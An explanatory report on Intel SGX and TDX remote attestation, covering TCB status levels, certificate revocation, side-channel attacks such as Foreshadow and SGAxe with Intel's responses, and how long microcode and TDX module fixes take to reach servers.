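| Neglected for years | 1 | 1 | 4 | None | Not supported |

The server with an old module has the newest microcode but drops to level C, because one low number is enough to fail a level. In Intel's published sample file, the UpToDate and OutOfDate levels have identical firmware numbers and differ only in the SVN of the provisioning certification enclave, which is 11 for UpToDate and 5 for OutOfDate. An owner could install every microcode and BIOS update and still have an out-of-date server because it lacks a newer version of that Intel enclave.

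A machine with numbers higher than those in level A also counts as UpToDate. An operator can therefore install a fix early without failing the check at a relying party that still has an older list.

A level cannot be UpToDate if Intel has published an advisory after the level's date and the current list enforces the fix. The hospital could use the dates to distinguish between OutOfDate levels, tolerating a server at level B, which lacks only recent fixes, and rejecting one at level C.

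### Where the version numbers come from

The hospital takes the version numbers from the PCK certificate, which Intel has signed, and not from the CPUSVN that the machine puts in the attestation. Suppose the administrator stole an attestation key under microcode version 2 and uses it to sign an attestation that falsely lists version 3. The stolen key was signed with the version 2 PCK, so he has to present the version 2 certificate. He can download the version 3 certificate for the same chip, but verification fails if he presents it, because his key was never signed with the version 3 PCK.

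This arrangement can also make an honest operator's patched server appear out of date to the hospital. A data centre may cache the certificates for all its machines locally so that they need no internet connection. If the cache has no version 3 certificate, a patched server has to attest under its version 2 key, which it can still derive. Under Intel's guide, the operator's software therefore matches the server's TCB to one of the cached certificates.

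A dishonest operator might also give the hospital an old list. The hospital's copy of TCB Info could come from the cloud company's cache, and last year's list, which rated version 2 UpToDate, still has a genuine Intel signature. Each list therefore includes its issue date and the date by which Intel will issue the next one, which are a month apart in Intel's sample. If the hospital rejects expired lists, the operator can use an old one for only roughly that long. Intel also raises the list's serial number with each TCB recovery, so the hospital can require a minimum number.

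Even a fresh list may rate a flawed version UpToDate for a while. Intel publishes an "early" and a "standard" edition of each update. The standard edition is the default, and it commonly enforces the fix 12 months later to give owners a grace period. Two relying parties can therefore check the same attestation on the same day and correctly get different statuses if they use different editions.

The relying party checks the version of Intel's quoting enclave as well as the microcode. The enclave has its own signed list of versions, because a flaw in it could expose the attestation key even on a machine whose processor is fully patched. For a virtual machine under TDX, the relying party also compares the SVNs of up to 16 TDX components, which it reads from the attestation.

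### What each status means

TCB Info has seven possible statuses for a processor's TCB level. The first four apply to machines that have all the fixes the list enforces.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has the fixes, and Intel lists nothing more to do. |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The machine has the fixes, but its owner may need to change a setting. |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The machine has the fixes, but the enclave's developer may need to add protection to the enclave's own code. |
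| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | The machine has the fixes, but both the settings and the enclave's code may need changes. |
| OutOfDate | The machine lacks a fix that the list enforces. |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The machine lacks a fix, and its owner may also need to change a setting. |
| Revoked | Intel has withdrawn trust from this level and considers the platform untrustworthy. |

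The statuses about configuration and software exist because some flaws need more than a microcode update. Intel lists several advisories that lead to ConfigurationNeeded if hyper-threading, which lets two programs share one processor core, is on. Others lead to it if the processor's built-in graphics are on or if software can change the processor's voltage. In these cases, the hospital can ask the cloud company to change the setting and attest again.

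SWHardeningNeeded is harder to resolve. The machine's owner can't remove it, because the remaining protection belongs in the enclave's code. Intel provides no data showing whether a given enclave has that protection, so hardened and unhardened enclaves get the same status. A relying party that insists on UpToDate would permanently reject such a machine, and one that always accepts SWHardeningNeeded would let in vulnerable enclaves. If the hospital's own developers added the protection and it knows the hash of the resulting program, it can accept SWHardeningNeeded for enclaves with that hash.

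TCB Info can also list the security advisories behind a status, which makes finer rules possible. The hospital might accept an out-of-date server if the only missing fix concerns a feature the hospital doesn't use. Such rules are reliable only if the list of advisories is complete. *Platform Security Guidance* acknowledges that Intel's verification library could leave out advisories about the TDX module, a problem that Intel first identified with TCB recovery 18 in 2024 and fixed in a release in late 2025. A rule that searched for a particular advisory might have missed it, but rules that relied only on the status and date were unaffected because those were still correct.

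### Out of date, revoked and refused

People who discuss SGX often use "revocation" to mean any of three different acts that can prevent a machine from using a service.

| Act | Who does it | What it covers | What the machine's owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking a version out of date | Intel, in TCB Info | Every machine in a processor family at that level | Install the fix and obtain the new certificate |
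| Revoking a chip's certificate | Intel, in a certificate revocation list | One chip or platform at one version | Nothing that restores that certificate |
| Refusing service | The relying party | Whatever its own rules specify | Meet the rules or go elsewhere |

Intel can mark a version out of date without suspecting that any particular machine has been compromised. It changes one entry in a list, and every machine at that level has the new status as soon as relying parties download the updated list. The machines' certificates remain valid. This method suits a flaw that every chip of a design shares.

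Revoking a certificate suits the opposite case, in which Intel distrusts one particular machine. Intel's intermediate authorities publish two lists of revoked PCK certificates, one for single-processor machines and one for multi-processor machines. The root authority can use a third list to revoke an intermediate certificate and everything beneath it. DCAP identifies individual machines, so Intel can name the one it distrusts, which it could not do under EPID.

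Each PCK certificate covers a single version, so revoking one does not by itself affect the same chip's certificates for other versions. Intel can also revoke the processor itself. Its registration service then rejects any server containing that processor, even if the server has been patched.

The word "Revoked" in TCB Info also causes confusion because it applies to a version, not to a chip. If Intel gave this status to level B in the example, every server at that level would become untrustworthy at once, without any entry in the certificate revocation lists. A careful relying party therefore has to check both the lists and the status.

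To turn a machine away, the hospital's own software has to read the status and withhold the decryption key. These steps by Intel don't stop software on the server from running, and its attestations will still have valid signatures unless a certificate has expired. Intel says developers generally require an up-to-date result, but their needs may vary with their use and tolerance for risk. In Intel's example, a relying party that accepts the risk may treat a machine as up to date if it lacks only fixes for issues of very low severity.

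## What did Foreshadow and later attacks break, and how did Intel respond?

A version number is useful to a relying party only if the repair behind it works. Foreshadow, the first real test of this, extracted attestation keys from Intel's own quoting enclave. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) write in *Foreshadow* that two groups found the attack independently. Researchers at KU Leuven notified Intel on 3 January 2018, and a group from Israel, the United States and Australia did so on 23 January. The attack became public on 14 August.

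### What Foreshadow obtained

SGX encrypts an enclave's data in main memory, but the processor has to decrypt the data to work on it and keeps the decrypted copy in the L1 cache, a small, fast memory inside each core. To save time, the affected processors started computing with data before they finished checking whether a program was allowed to read it. If the check failed, they discarded the result, but the discarded work left measurable traces. Foreshadow used those traces to read enclave data from the cache.

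Unlike earlier attacks of this kind on SGX, Foreshadow did not need a weakness in the enclave's own code. An attacker with administrator rights could even read data from an enclave that was not running, by making the processor load that data into the cache. The basic attack did not require those rights. In a retrospective a year later, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* that SGX could not protect secrets even from another customer on the same cloud server.

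The researchers then turned the attack on the enclaves that Intel had written for SGX itself:

1. They read the quoting enclave's sealing key.
2. With that key they decrypted the file on disk that held the machine's attestation key.
3. They used the attestation key to sign statements about software that was running outside SGX, under their full control.
4. They sent the forged statements to Intel's attestation service, which approved them.

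The flaw was in the processor, so the quoting enclave was vulnerable even though specialists had written it and it erased sensitive data as soon as possible. Van Bulck and colleagues also extracted keys from the enclave that decides which other enclaves may start, and used them to launch rogue enclaves.

This meant that an administrator at the cloud company could run the hospital's software in an emulator and read the scans. The administrator could also tamper with stored files or invent the results of a computation. The hospital would probably never find out, since Foreshadow leaves no traces in typical log files.

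Intel's investigation found that the underlying flaw extended beyond SGX. Two related attacks could read memory belonging to the operating system, the hypervisor or other virtual machines, so operating systems and hypervisors needed fixes as well as the processor.

### Why one stolen key mattered to everyone

The administrator could impersonate the hospital's server without attacking it, by buying any vulnerable computer, extracting its attestation key at home and using that key. EPID signatures conceal which chip in a group made them, so the hospital could not tell that the signature came from a different machine. Van Bulck and colleagues point out that one leaked key could let anyone run any number of fake machines until Intel revoked it.

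Each group contained millions of chips, according to *SGAxe*, a 2020 paper by Van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues on a later attack. The paper adds that the damage was smaller than it might have been, because Intel did not recommend unlinkable signatures by default, and a provider that used linkable ones could notice that many supposed servers were using the same key.

However, linkable signatures do little for a hospital that rents one server. The hospital expects to see one pseudonym and sees one, so it cannot tell that the key behind it came from a laptop. Intel did not know which keys thieves had copied, so it had to distrust the whole vulnerable version.

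### Intel's response in 2018

*Foreshadow-NG* (Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018), a technical report published on the day of disclosure, describes the first two steps below. The other three are the ordinary steps of a TCB recovery.

1. New microcode clears the L1 cache whenever an enclave stops running. It also does so after the instructions that an administrator could use to load an idle enclave's data.
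2. The chip includes the hyper-threading setting in every key it derives, and each attestation states whether hyper-threading is on.
3. The patched microcode has a higher CPUSVN.
4. A patched machine registers a new attestation key, which belongs to a group for the new version.
5. Intel's attestation service flags machines that still use the old version as out of date.

Weisse and colleagues do not mention the CPUSVN, so the evidence for the third step is indirect. According to Intel's notes on attestation, the company wrote a separate document for each SGX recovery from 2018 on. In their survey, van Schaik and colleagues treat machines with the status GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE as ones from which Foreshadow can still extract keys. The attestation service could have distinguished these machines from patched ones only if the version had changed. The survey dates the microcode fix to the second quarter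 of 2018, so Intel had it before the flaw became public.

Closing the flaw is one of the three requirements of recovery, and the new microcode did so only partly. Clearing the cache removes the data an enclave leaves behind, but a running enclave must keep its data there. When hyper-threading is on, a second program on the same core shares that cache. The researchers had demonstrated Foreshadow from such a program before the patch. They had not yet repeated the attack on patched machines, and Weisse and colleagues could not say whether it still worked.

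Intel dealt with this by making keys depend on whether hyper-threading is enabled in the BIOS, as well as on the security version. Suppose the administrator registers the server's attestation key while hyper-threading is off, then turns it on to attack. The chip now derives different keys, so he cannot decrypt the file that holds the attestation key. SGX already protected against an owner who reloads old microcode in the same way. The administrator can still run the server with hyper-threading on, so the hospital has to decide whether it trusts a server in that state.

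Requiring hyper-threading to be off could slow the whole machine considerably, including programs that don't use SGX. Intel had advertised the feature as improving performance by up to 30%. A data centre can turn it off on all its servers, but Weisse and colleagues doubted that companies whose enclaves run on customers' own computers could persuade non-experts to change a BIOS setting.

New keys were the most successful part of the response. Foreshadow read enclave memory, including keys that the processor had already derived, but not the secret used to derive them, which only the key-derivation hardware can access. The stolen keys therefore could not be used to compute the new version's keys, and a copied attestation key could sign only for the old group.

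Relying parties had to decide whether to reject that group, and some didn't reject it. CyberLink's PowerDVD continued to accept out-of-date machines, which compromised the discs it was supposed to protect.

### A key stolen from a fully patched machine

Attacks after Foreshadow soon showed that a recovery can meet all three requirements for one flaw and still not protect against the next. CacheOut read enclave memory on machines that had Intel's earlier repairs, and SGAxe used CacheOut to steal an attestation key.

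Van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues tested it on a computer with all available updates, including the microcode against Foreshadow and four later attacks. They took the sealing key from the quoting enclave that Intel had signed and released, in a build that Intel had just hardened against another attack. The enclave erased the key immediately after use, so they had only a short time to catch it. The sealing key protected the attestation key, and with that they could build an emulator that passed Intel's entire attestation process.

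Intel's earlier microcode overwrote certain processor buffers so that other programs could not read what an enclave had left there. The overwriting worked as designed, but enclave data was still in the cache, and CacheOut bypassed the fix by causing that data to move back into a buffer afterward.

The attack also needed TSX, a processor feature that operating systems had disabled on newer Intel machines, so the researchers turned it back on. SGX's threat model includes this possibility because the owner controls the operating system. A safe setting protects an enclave from the owner only if the processor enforces it or the attestation reveals any change to it.

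The researchers had notified Intel in October 2019 and published the first results on 27 January 2020 by agreement with the company. The microcode that repaired the flaw was due on 9 June. For more than four months, the flaw was public and even processors with the newest available version number were vulnerable. A relying party that checked every signature and accepted only fully patched machines could still have sent its secrets to an emulator.

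### Later rounds

The table adds further attacks. Its descriptions of what leaked and its microcode dates come from the survey by van Schaik and colleagues. The last column combines the survey's recommendations with the conditions Intel attaches to attestation results. "MDS" stands for microarchitectural data sampling, a family of attacks that read data passing through a processor's internal buffers.

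| Attack | Public | What the attacker obtained | Repair in microcode | What the owner or developer still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 2018 | Enclave memory and registers, attestation keys | Clears the cache (Q2 2018) | Turn off hyper-threading |
| MDS | 2019 | Data that an enclave was reading or writing | Clears internal buffers (Q1 to Q3 2019) | Turn off hyper-threading |
| Graphics flaw (INTEL-SA-00219) | 2019 | The first 8 bytes of every cache line, including half of a derived key | Yes (Q4 2019) | Turn off the built-in graphics |
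| Plundervolt | 2019 | AES keys, by lowering the voltage until the processor made errors | Disables voltage control by software (Q4 2019) | Keep voltage control locked |
| Load value injection | 2020 | Enclave memory and keys, depending on the enclave's code | None listed | Rebuild the enclave with added protection |
| CacheOut and SGAxe | 2020 | Enclave memory, attestation keys | Yes (Q2 2020) | Nothing listed |
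| CrossTalk | 2020 | Derived keys and random numbers, from another core | Makes cores take turns with a shared buffer and clears it (Q2 2020) | Nothing listed |
| MMIO Stale Data | 2022 | Derived keys and random numbers | Yes (Q4 2022) | Turn off hyper-threading, and protect the enclave's code |
| ÆPIC Leak | 2022 | Part of enclave memory, and registers | Yes (Q4 2022) | Turn off hyper-threading, and protect the enclave's code |
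| Downfall | 2023 | Vector registers, which often hold data during AES encryption | Yes (Q3 2023) | Nothing listed |

Even the small amounts in the third column can be enough to reveal a key. The graphics flaw exposed only 8 bytes in each cache line, and ÆPIC Leak missed a large part of memory, but a 128-bit key is 16 bytes long, and encryption programs often store an expanded form of it with a lot of redundancy. In 2022, van Schaik and colleagues used ÆPIC Leak to recover fragments of an expanded AES key and calculated the rest. Intel had delayed enforcing the fix, so it still rated the server they used as trusted. The key gave them the master secret of a blockchain called Secret Network.

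CrossTalk worked from a different core than the enclave's, through a buffer that all the cores shared. Turning off hyper-threading did not stop it, because that only keeps an attacker off the enclave's own core. CrossTalk could copy random numbers as the processor delivered them to an enclave. With some digital signature schemes, anyone who knows the random number used to make a signature can work out the private key.

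These attacks extracted enclave data and keys that the chip had derived for a particular version, but apparently no root key. A microcode update could therefore still give the chip keys that the attackers lacked. On this evidence, Intel's key derivation withstood the attacks far better than its enclave isolation did.

TCB recovery requires an update from Intel, however. Downfall also affected Skylake, the 2015 generation that introduced SGX, but Intel had stopped supporting those chips by 2023, and the survey lists no fix for them. The chips could presumably have derived keys for a new version from their root keys, but there was no new microcode to raise the version.

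The survey also finds that Intel repeatedly applied much the same fixes. Processors unaffected by one flaw usually received similar fixes after the next. Sanctum, an academic alternative to SGX, had proposed clearing or dividing every part of the processor that an enclave shares with other programs. Intel did this one part at a time, after each was shown to leak.

### Repairs that became conditions

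Microcode alone was enough for only three of the ten rounds in the table. The other seven depended at least partly on someone outside Intel choosing a safe setting or changing an enclave's code.

With hyper-threading on, clearing an enclave's data after the enclave stops doesn't protect that data while the enclave is running. Intel could have refused to run enclaves with hyper-threading on, but many customers would have had to give up either SGX or a good deal of performance. Intel instead reported whether hyper-threading was on and let relying parties decide whether to accept it.

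Attestation can cover this kind of setting reasonably well because the processor can detect it. After Plundervolt, for example, an owner who locked the voltage control could prove it with a new attestation.

Load value injection feeds false data into calculations that the processor performs ahead of time while running an enclave's code, and can make the code reveal its own secrets. Intel responded by having instructions added to enclave code that make the processor wait at dangerous points. Enclave developers have to rebuild their programs with a compiler that inserts these instructions, and Intel did the same for its own enclaves. Load value injection is one of the flaws behind the attestation status SWHardeningNeeded, which doesn't show whether an enclave has this protection.

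Van Schaik and colleagues note that the microcode against MDS may also partly block load value injection, because it clears some of the same buffers. Intel has not confirmed this, so developers cannot rely on it. The hospital faces similar uncertainty if it uses another company's enclaves. It can recognise a program by its hash but cannot tell from the hash how the developer compiled it, so it has to ask the developer or inspect and rebuild the code itself.

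These conditions also accumulate. In 2018, the hospital had to check the version and the hyper-threading setting. By the end of 2022, depending on the processor, it might also have had to consider the graphics, the voltage control and the enclave's protection against several flaws. A CPUSVN can show that a chip has the latest microcode, but for many of these processors that no longer means the chip is safe for a given program.

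### The 2026 review of TDX

Recent rounds of attack and response have shifted towards TDX. Kisand and Randmets (2025) point out in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* that TDX has a considerably larger TCB than SGX, because a virtual machine usually contains an operating system and many other programs. TDX also depends on the TDX module, an Intel program that runs in a protected processor mode and keeps virtual machines separate from the cloud provider's software.

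Version 1.5 of the TDX module added live migration, which moves a running protected virtual machine to another server. Live migration and support for nested virtual machines together added 34,862 lines of code to the module. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that Google carried out with Intel's help in 2025. The reviewers read the code, built tools to test it on a real server, and used Google's Gemini models in the analysis. They found five vulnerabilities, and SecurityWeek reports another 35 bugs, weaknesses and possible improvements.

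The most serious vulnerability let a cloud operator switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode during migration, which gave the operator access to all of the machine's memory. The hospital could have successfully attested its virtual machine and sent its decryption key, and the operator could then have read the key by starting a migration. The other four flaws could expose some of the module's own confidential memory. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws against its customers.

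Intel fixed these flaws in its 21st TCB recovery. Swidowski and colleagues wrote that Intel would start a recovery after disclosure on 10 February 2026, the date Intel gives for recovery 21. The recovery covers advisory INTEL-SA-01397, in which Intel (2026) lists all five vulnerabilities and credits the Google reviewers. The repaired module versions (1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14, depending on the processor) also match.

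The one discrepancy is in Intel's summary table for the recovery, which names only three of the five beside the advisory number.

| Vulnerability | What an attacker could obtain | Found by | Named in the recovery table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | Full control of a virtual machine that allows migration | Google | Yes |
| CVE-2025-32007 | Up to 8 KB of the module's memory at a time | Google | Yes |
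| CVE-2025-32467 | Some of the module's memory | Google | Yes |
| CVE-2025-27572 | Some of the module's memory | Google | No |
| CVE-2025-27940 | Some of the module's memory | Google | No |
| CVE-2025-31944 | No data, but could interrupt service | Intel | Yes |

The two missing numbers look like an omission in the table, because the advisory covers them and the same module update fixes them. Recovery 21 also covers slightly more than Google's review. It includes the flaw that Intel's own staff found and another memory error in the module, which has a separate advisory, INTEL-SA-01314.

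Unlike in the 2018 recovery, attackers could not use any of these five flaws to get the key that signs attestations. For TDX, that key belongs to an SGX quoting enclave outside the module. A relying party still had to know which module versions were vulnerable, but it could trust the version number in a vulnerable server's attestation because these flaws did not let attackers forge the number of a safe version.

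Even so, part of the remedy was again a condition to check in the attestation. Swidowski and colleagues advised that, until operators had installed the fix everywhere, customers should confirm that their virtual machines did not permit migration. Customers who do permit it need a policy that sets minimum SVNs for the destination, because otherwise a virtual machine could move from a repaired server to a vulnerable one. Intel supplied the repaired modules between September and December 2025, but its default list does not enforce the fix until 10 February 2027.

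Recovery 21 was Intel's fifth in two years, and Intel soon disclosed more flaws in the repaired module. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) published an advisory on three vulnerabilities that its own employees had found. They affect module versions up to 1.5.28 and 2.0.16, including the versions that fixed the flaws Google found. The most serious could expose confidential data and let an attacker gain privileges, though Intel rates the attack as highly complex.

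On the same day, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw in the library that relying parties use to verify attestations. The library could return too little detail for a customer to check a platform's security. Relying parties have to update their own copies of the library, because updating the server does not fix the flaw.

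## How long does a fix take to reach machines?

A microcode fix usually reaches a machine as part of a new BIOS, in five steps:

1. Intel writes and signs the new microcode.
2. The motherboard or server manufacturer builds it into a new BIOS for each affected product, tests the result and posts it for download.
3. The machine's owner installs the new BIOS and restarts.
4. The BIOS loads the microcode, and the chip derives its keys for the new version.
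5. The owner obtains a new attestation key or certificate for that version.

Manufacturers are slow at step 2 because a faulty BIOS update can leave a motherboard unable to start. Van Schaik and colleagues note that manufacturers have to vet each update separately for every product. Owners are slow at step 3 because, given the same risk, manufacturers generally recommend a BIOS update only when it is absolutely necessary. In *SGX.Fail*, a set of slides on the same research, Genkin and Garman describe installation as a complicated manual process that requires an experienced user.

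An operating system can also load microcode, so a fix doesn't always have to wait for the motherboard manufacturer. Intel publishes a package of microcode files for Linux, but it prefers loading through the BIOS, and only some of its processors accept updates from the operating system.

### Why an update from the operating system did not count

Suppose the BIOS on the hospital's rented server contains microcode version 2, and the operating system loads version 3 after starting. The processor now runs the repaired microcode, but its attestations still show version 2.

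According to van Schaik and colleagues, SGX machines that used EPID derived their keys before the operating system started. The BIOS had loaded version 2 by then, so the chip could derive keys only for version 2 and below. Intel's attestation service therefore returned GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, the same status it returned for servers whose owners had done nothing. The owner needed a BIOS that contained version 3 to change that status.

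Intel (2021) explains in a white paper on microcode updates that an enclave is only as secure as the oldest microcode that ran it or created anything it relies on. If an enclave ran under version 2, an attacker may already have read its secrets, and loading version 3 does not undo that. The processor therefore keeps the version it recorded at the first use of SGX until the next restart. The first use of SGX is a slightly later cut-off than the one van Schaik and colleagues give, but in either account an update loaded on a server with running enclaves comes too late.

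Van Schaik and colleagues also suggest that Intel turned to motherboard manufacturers because the operating system is untrusted under SGX and so can't be relied on to install updates. This explanation is less convincing, because the BIOS is also untrusted, and an owner can ignore a BIOS update just as easily.

### How long BIOS updates took

To measure the delay, van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers: ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The release notes were inconsistent, so they used software to extract the microcode from the files. They found roughly 173,000 microcode updates. About 5,300 were the first on a particular device to fix one of six known vulnerabilities that undermined SGX attestation.

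The delay for each first fix is the number of days since the vulnerability became public. HP had the shortest median delay, at 25 days, and Lenovo the longest, at 125. The median manufacturer took 52 days to provide fixes for half of its products. Some products had a fix before disclosure, while others had none for many months.

These figures show when an owner could first download a fix. Van Schaik and colleagues could not check remotely which BIOS a machine was running, but they suspect that many owners never install the update. They also assumed that every product that could get a fix had one by the end of the survey, so products that manufacturers abandoned do not lengthen the median. For both reasons, the typical machine probably stayed vulnerable for more than 52 days.

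Other problems with the data are harder to assess. Manufacturers sometimes delete old BIOS updates without a record of their contents, which could make a fix look later than it was. The researchers also had to rely on the manufacturers' upload dates, and they may have missed microcode in files with unusual formats. The survey covers only files that six companies posted publicly, so it does not show how quickly large cloud companies patch their own servers.

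A second measurement covered all microcode, including updates unrelated to security. It measured the delay from when a microcode version first appeared in any manufacturer's BIOS. HP and MSI had the shortest median delay for Intel microcode, at 37 days, and Lenovo had the longest, at 329. Genkin and Garman's slides give 37 to 329 days as the delay after major SGX vulnerabilities, but in the paper that range comes from this broader measurement.

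The overall median was 61 days for Intel microcode and 98 days for AMD microcode. For AMD, the slowest manufacturer was again Lenovo, at 1,043 days, though van Schaik and colleagues suspect their method produced that number. They conclude that security fixes move faster than other microcode updates but much more slowly than fixes to ordinary software. They cite a study by Li and colleagues in which 78.8% of software vulnerabilities had a fix by the day of disclosure.

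### Microsoft was sometimes faster

Van Schaik and colleagues also recorded when Microsoft released Windows updates for the six vulnerabilities.

| Vulnerability | Disclosure | Microsoft's update | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative Store Bypass | 21 May 2018 | 10 July 2018 | 50 |
| Foreshadow | 14 August 2018 | 21 August 2018 | 7 |
| MDS | 14 May 2019 | 14 May 2019 | 0 |
| CacheOut | 9 June 2020 | 31 August 2020 | 83 |
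| CrossTalk | 9 June 2020 | 31 August 2020 | 83 |
| Platypus, which infers keys from power consumption | 10 November 2020 | 10 November 2020 | 0 |

Microsoft released three of the six fixes within a week, and its longest delay was 83 days. The table understates the wait for the CacheOut fix. The vulnerability was already public on 27 January, and Windows users waited 217 days from then, mostly because Intel had no fix to distribute.

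The median of Microsoft's six delays is about 28 days, close to HP's 25, though six releases are too few for a firm comparison. Microsoft's advantage was probably easier distribution, because one Windows update can serve machines from many manufacturers and owners do not have to find the right BIOS for their motherboard.

None of these updates restored a machine's attestation status, because Windows loaded the microcode too late in start-up. Van Schaik and colleagues concluded that operating systems would be a practical way to deliver SGX fixes if a running machine could change its security version.

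### Changing the version without a restart

Intel created an instruction for this purpose, called EUPDATESVN, and introduced it with the Ice Lake generation of processors. It replaces the processor's record of its microcode version, but only when no enclave is left from before the update. The procedure is as follows:

1. The operator shuts down every enclave on the machine and prevents new ones from starting.
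2. The operating system marks every page of SGX's protected memory as unused.
3. It loads the new microcode on all the processor's cores.
4. It runs EUPDATESVN. The processor checks that the protected memory is empty, generates a new random paging key and records the new version.
5. The operator restarts the enclaves, which can now obtain keys for the new version and attest to it.

Intel's white paper puts step 3 first so that enclaves can keep running while the microcode loads. The order does not affect security, because EUPDATESVN cannot run until the memory is empty.

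The paging key protects enclave data that the operating system moves to ordinary memory when protected memory runs short. The processor picks this key at random rather than deriving it from the root keys, so a higher SVN alone would not change it. If an attacker had stolen the old key, the replacement would make it useless for the new enclaves.

Emptying the memory is the disruptive step, because all enclaves on the server have to stop at the same time, even if they belong to different customers. In her patch for Linux, the Intel engineer Elena Reshetova explains that SGX attestation was designed to treat every running enclave as compromised whenever a microcode update affects SGX. An enclave that kept running through the update could carry an attacker's changes and then attest under the new version. The hospital's enclave therefore has to restart and either reopen its encrypted files or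 get the decryption key from the hospital.

### Four years to reach Linux

EUPDATESVN also needs operating system support. Intel published the white paper in September 2021, and Zhang (2022) proposed the first version of Linux support the following March. That version automatically destroyed all running enclaves and then ran EUPDATESVN.

Linux did not adopt that approach. Reshetova (2025), in *Enable automatic SVN updates for SGX enclaves*, calls it too intrusive because it would have destroyed enclaves after every microcode update, even though few updates raise the SVN. In her version, Linux tries EUPDATESVN when a program opens SGX and nothing else on the machine is using SGX. Operators can choose when to shut down their enclaves, and the next enclave to start uses the new version.

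Reviewers also found a case in which the update could fail. The processor needs fresh random data for the paging key, and Reshetova could exhaust the supply with a stress test. An early draft would have let the enclave start anyway, on the old version. Kai Huang, a reviewer, asked why Linux shouldn't return an error so that the program could try again, and the next draft returned one. The attestation would still have shown the old version, so the danger was that an operator would think the update had succeeded.

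On 1 December 2025, Hansen asked Linus Torvalds to add the feature to Linux 6.19 (*x86/sgx for 6.19-rc1*, 2025). Without it, Hansen wrote, anyone who updated microcode had to reboot before enclaves could attest to the update. Linux 6.19 came out more than four years after Intel's white paper (KernelNewbies, *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026*, 2026).

Cloud companies have the most to gain from EUPDATESVN, since a restart interrupts every customer on the server. Reshetova asked Google to test the feature, and the final commit that Linux accepted from her lists a Google engineer as a tester. This suggests that Google is interested, but doesn't show that it uses EUPDATESVN in its data centres. No major cloud provider appears to have announced using it.

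### Updating TDX under running virtual machines

TDX goes further and lets virtual machines survive an update to the TDX module. The BIOS normally loads this module when the server starts. A second protected program, the persistent SEAM loader, can install a newer module while the server is running.

*Runtime TDX module update support* (Gao, 2026) describes how Linux updates the TDX module at runtime. All protected virtual machines pause while the loader replaces the module, then resume. If the update fails, for instance because the operator chose an incompatible module, the server loses every protected virtual machine and the operator has to reboot it before starting new ones. This works only for updates that change the last of the version number's three parts. A server can go from 1.5.16 to 1.5.24 if Intel lists the two as compatible, but not from 1.5 to 2.0.

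The operator has to check that the new module is compatible with the processor, the Linux kernel, the loader and the module already running. The server's update log has limited space, and if it fills up, the module can't be updated again until a reboot. Gao (2026), in *Document TDX module update*, calls the feature "thorny" to use correctly and intends it for informed administrators or for software that handles the pitfalls. An update installed this way lasts only until the next reboot, when the BIOS loads its own copy of the module again.

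Attestation is also more complicated than with EUPDATESVN, because the virtual machine has run under two modules. Its attestation contains one set of version numbers for the module that launched it and another for the module running now, and the update changes only the second set. Suppose the hospital's virtual machine started under a module that let the operator read its memory. The current module is safe after the update, but the operator may already have copied the hospital's key. A cautious hospital would therefore check both sets and, if the launch module was vulnerable, might insist on a new virtual machine and a new key.

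Hansen (2026) submitted this feature in *x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1* on 15 June 2026, and Torvalds (2026) merged it the next day. Linux 7.2 followed in August. TCB recovery 21 had already begun in February, so operators with an unmodified Linux kernel had to restart their servers to replace the module.

### Which fixes still need a BIOS update

Neither feature has made the BIOS unnecessary. Intel categorizes each fix by how the owner must install it for attestation to reflect it. A warm restart reboots the machine without cutting the power, while a cold restart cuts it.

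| Intel's category | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|
| MCU | Load new microcode, which takes effect while the machine runs |
| MCU_OSPL_SGX_TCBR | Load microcode from the operating system, stop all enclaves and run EUPDATESVN |
| MCU_OSPL_TDX_TCBR | Load microcode from the operating system while virtual machines are preserved |
| TDX_M | Install a new TDX module while virtual machines are preserved |
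| SGX_E | Replace and reload one of Intel's own enclaves |
| MCU_BIOS_TCBR | Install a BIOS that contains the new microcode |
| ACM_BIOS | Install a BIOS that contains a new code module, then do a cold restart |
| ACM_SINIT | Update Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, lose all virtual machines and do a cold restart |

If the software on a server cannot preserve virtual machines or run EUPDATESVN, a warm restart is enough for the two OSPL categories and TDX_M. For the OSPL categories, the operating system must then load the microcode before the first enclave starts. Intel tells owners who cannot load it that early to treat the fix as one that needs a BIOS update.

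The next table applies these categories to Intel's main server processors. A recovery often covers several flaws, so each cell gives the most demanding action Intel lists for that processor.

| Processor | Recovery 17 (February 2024) | Recovery 18 (September and November 2024) | Recovery 19 (May 2025) | Recovery 20 (August 2025) | Recovery 21 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd-generation Xeon (Ice Lake) | Not affected | BIOS and cold restart | Microcode from the operating system | Not affected | Not affected |
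| 4th-generation Xeon (Sapphire Rapids) | BIOS | BIOS and cold restart | Not affected | BIOS | TDX module |
| 5th-generation Xeon (Emerald Rapids) | Not affected | BIOS and cold restart | Not affected | BIOS | TDX module |
| Xeon 6 with E-cores (Sierra Forest) | Not affected | Not affected | BIOS and cold restart | BIOS | TDX module |
| Xeon 6 with P-cores (Granite Rapids) | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | BIOS | TDX module |

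Owners had to install a new BIOS in nine of the 14 cases where a recovery affected a processor, and four of those nine also required a cold restart. The other five cases allowed an update without a restart. Fourth-generation Xeon servers needed a new BIOS for three of the four recoveries that affected them.

Both BIOS fixes in recovery 20 (INTEL-SA-01313 and INTEL-SA-01367) involve MCHECK, code that checks the machine's configuration during start-up. The operating system cannot deliver these fixes, probably because the flawed code finishes running before the operating system starts.

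A correctly patched machine may also fail the check. In recovery 19, Intel intended to accept microcode loaded by the operating system as a fix for INTEL-SA-01153, but because of what it called an "implementation oversight", its early list also required a BIOS update. From mid-May until 8 August 2025, relying parties that used this list treated some correctly patched servers as unpatched. After the correction, operators had to fetch new certificates and refresh their cached lists.

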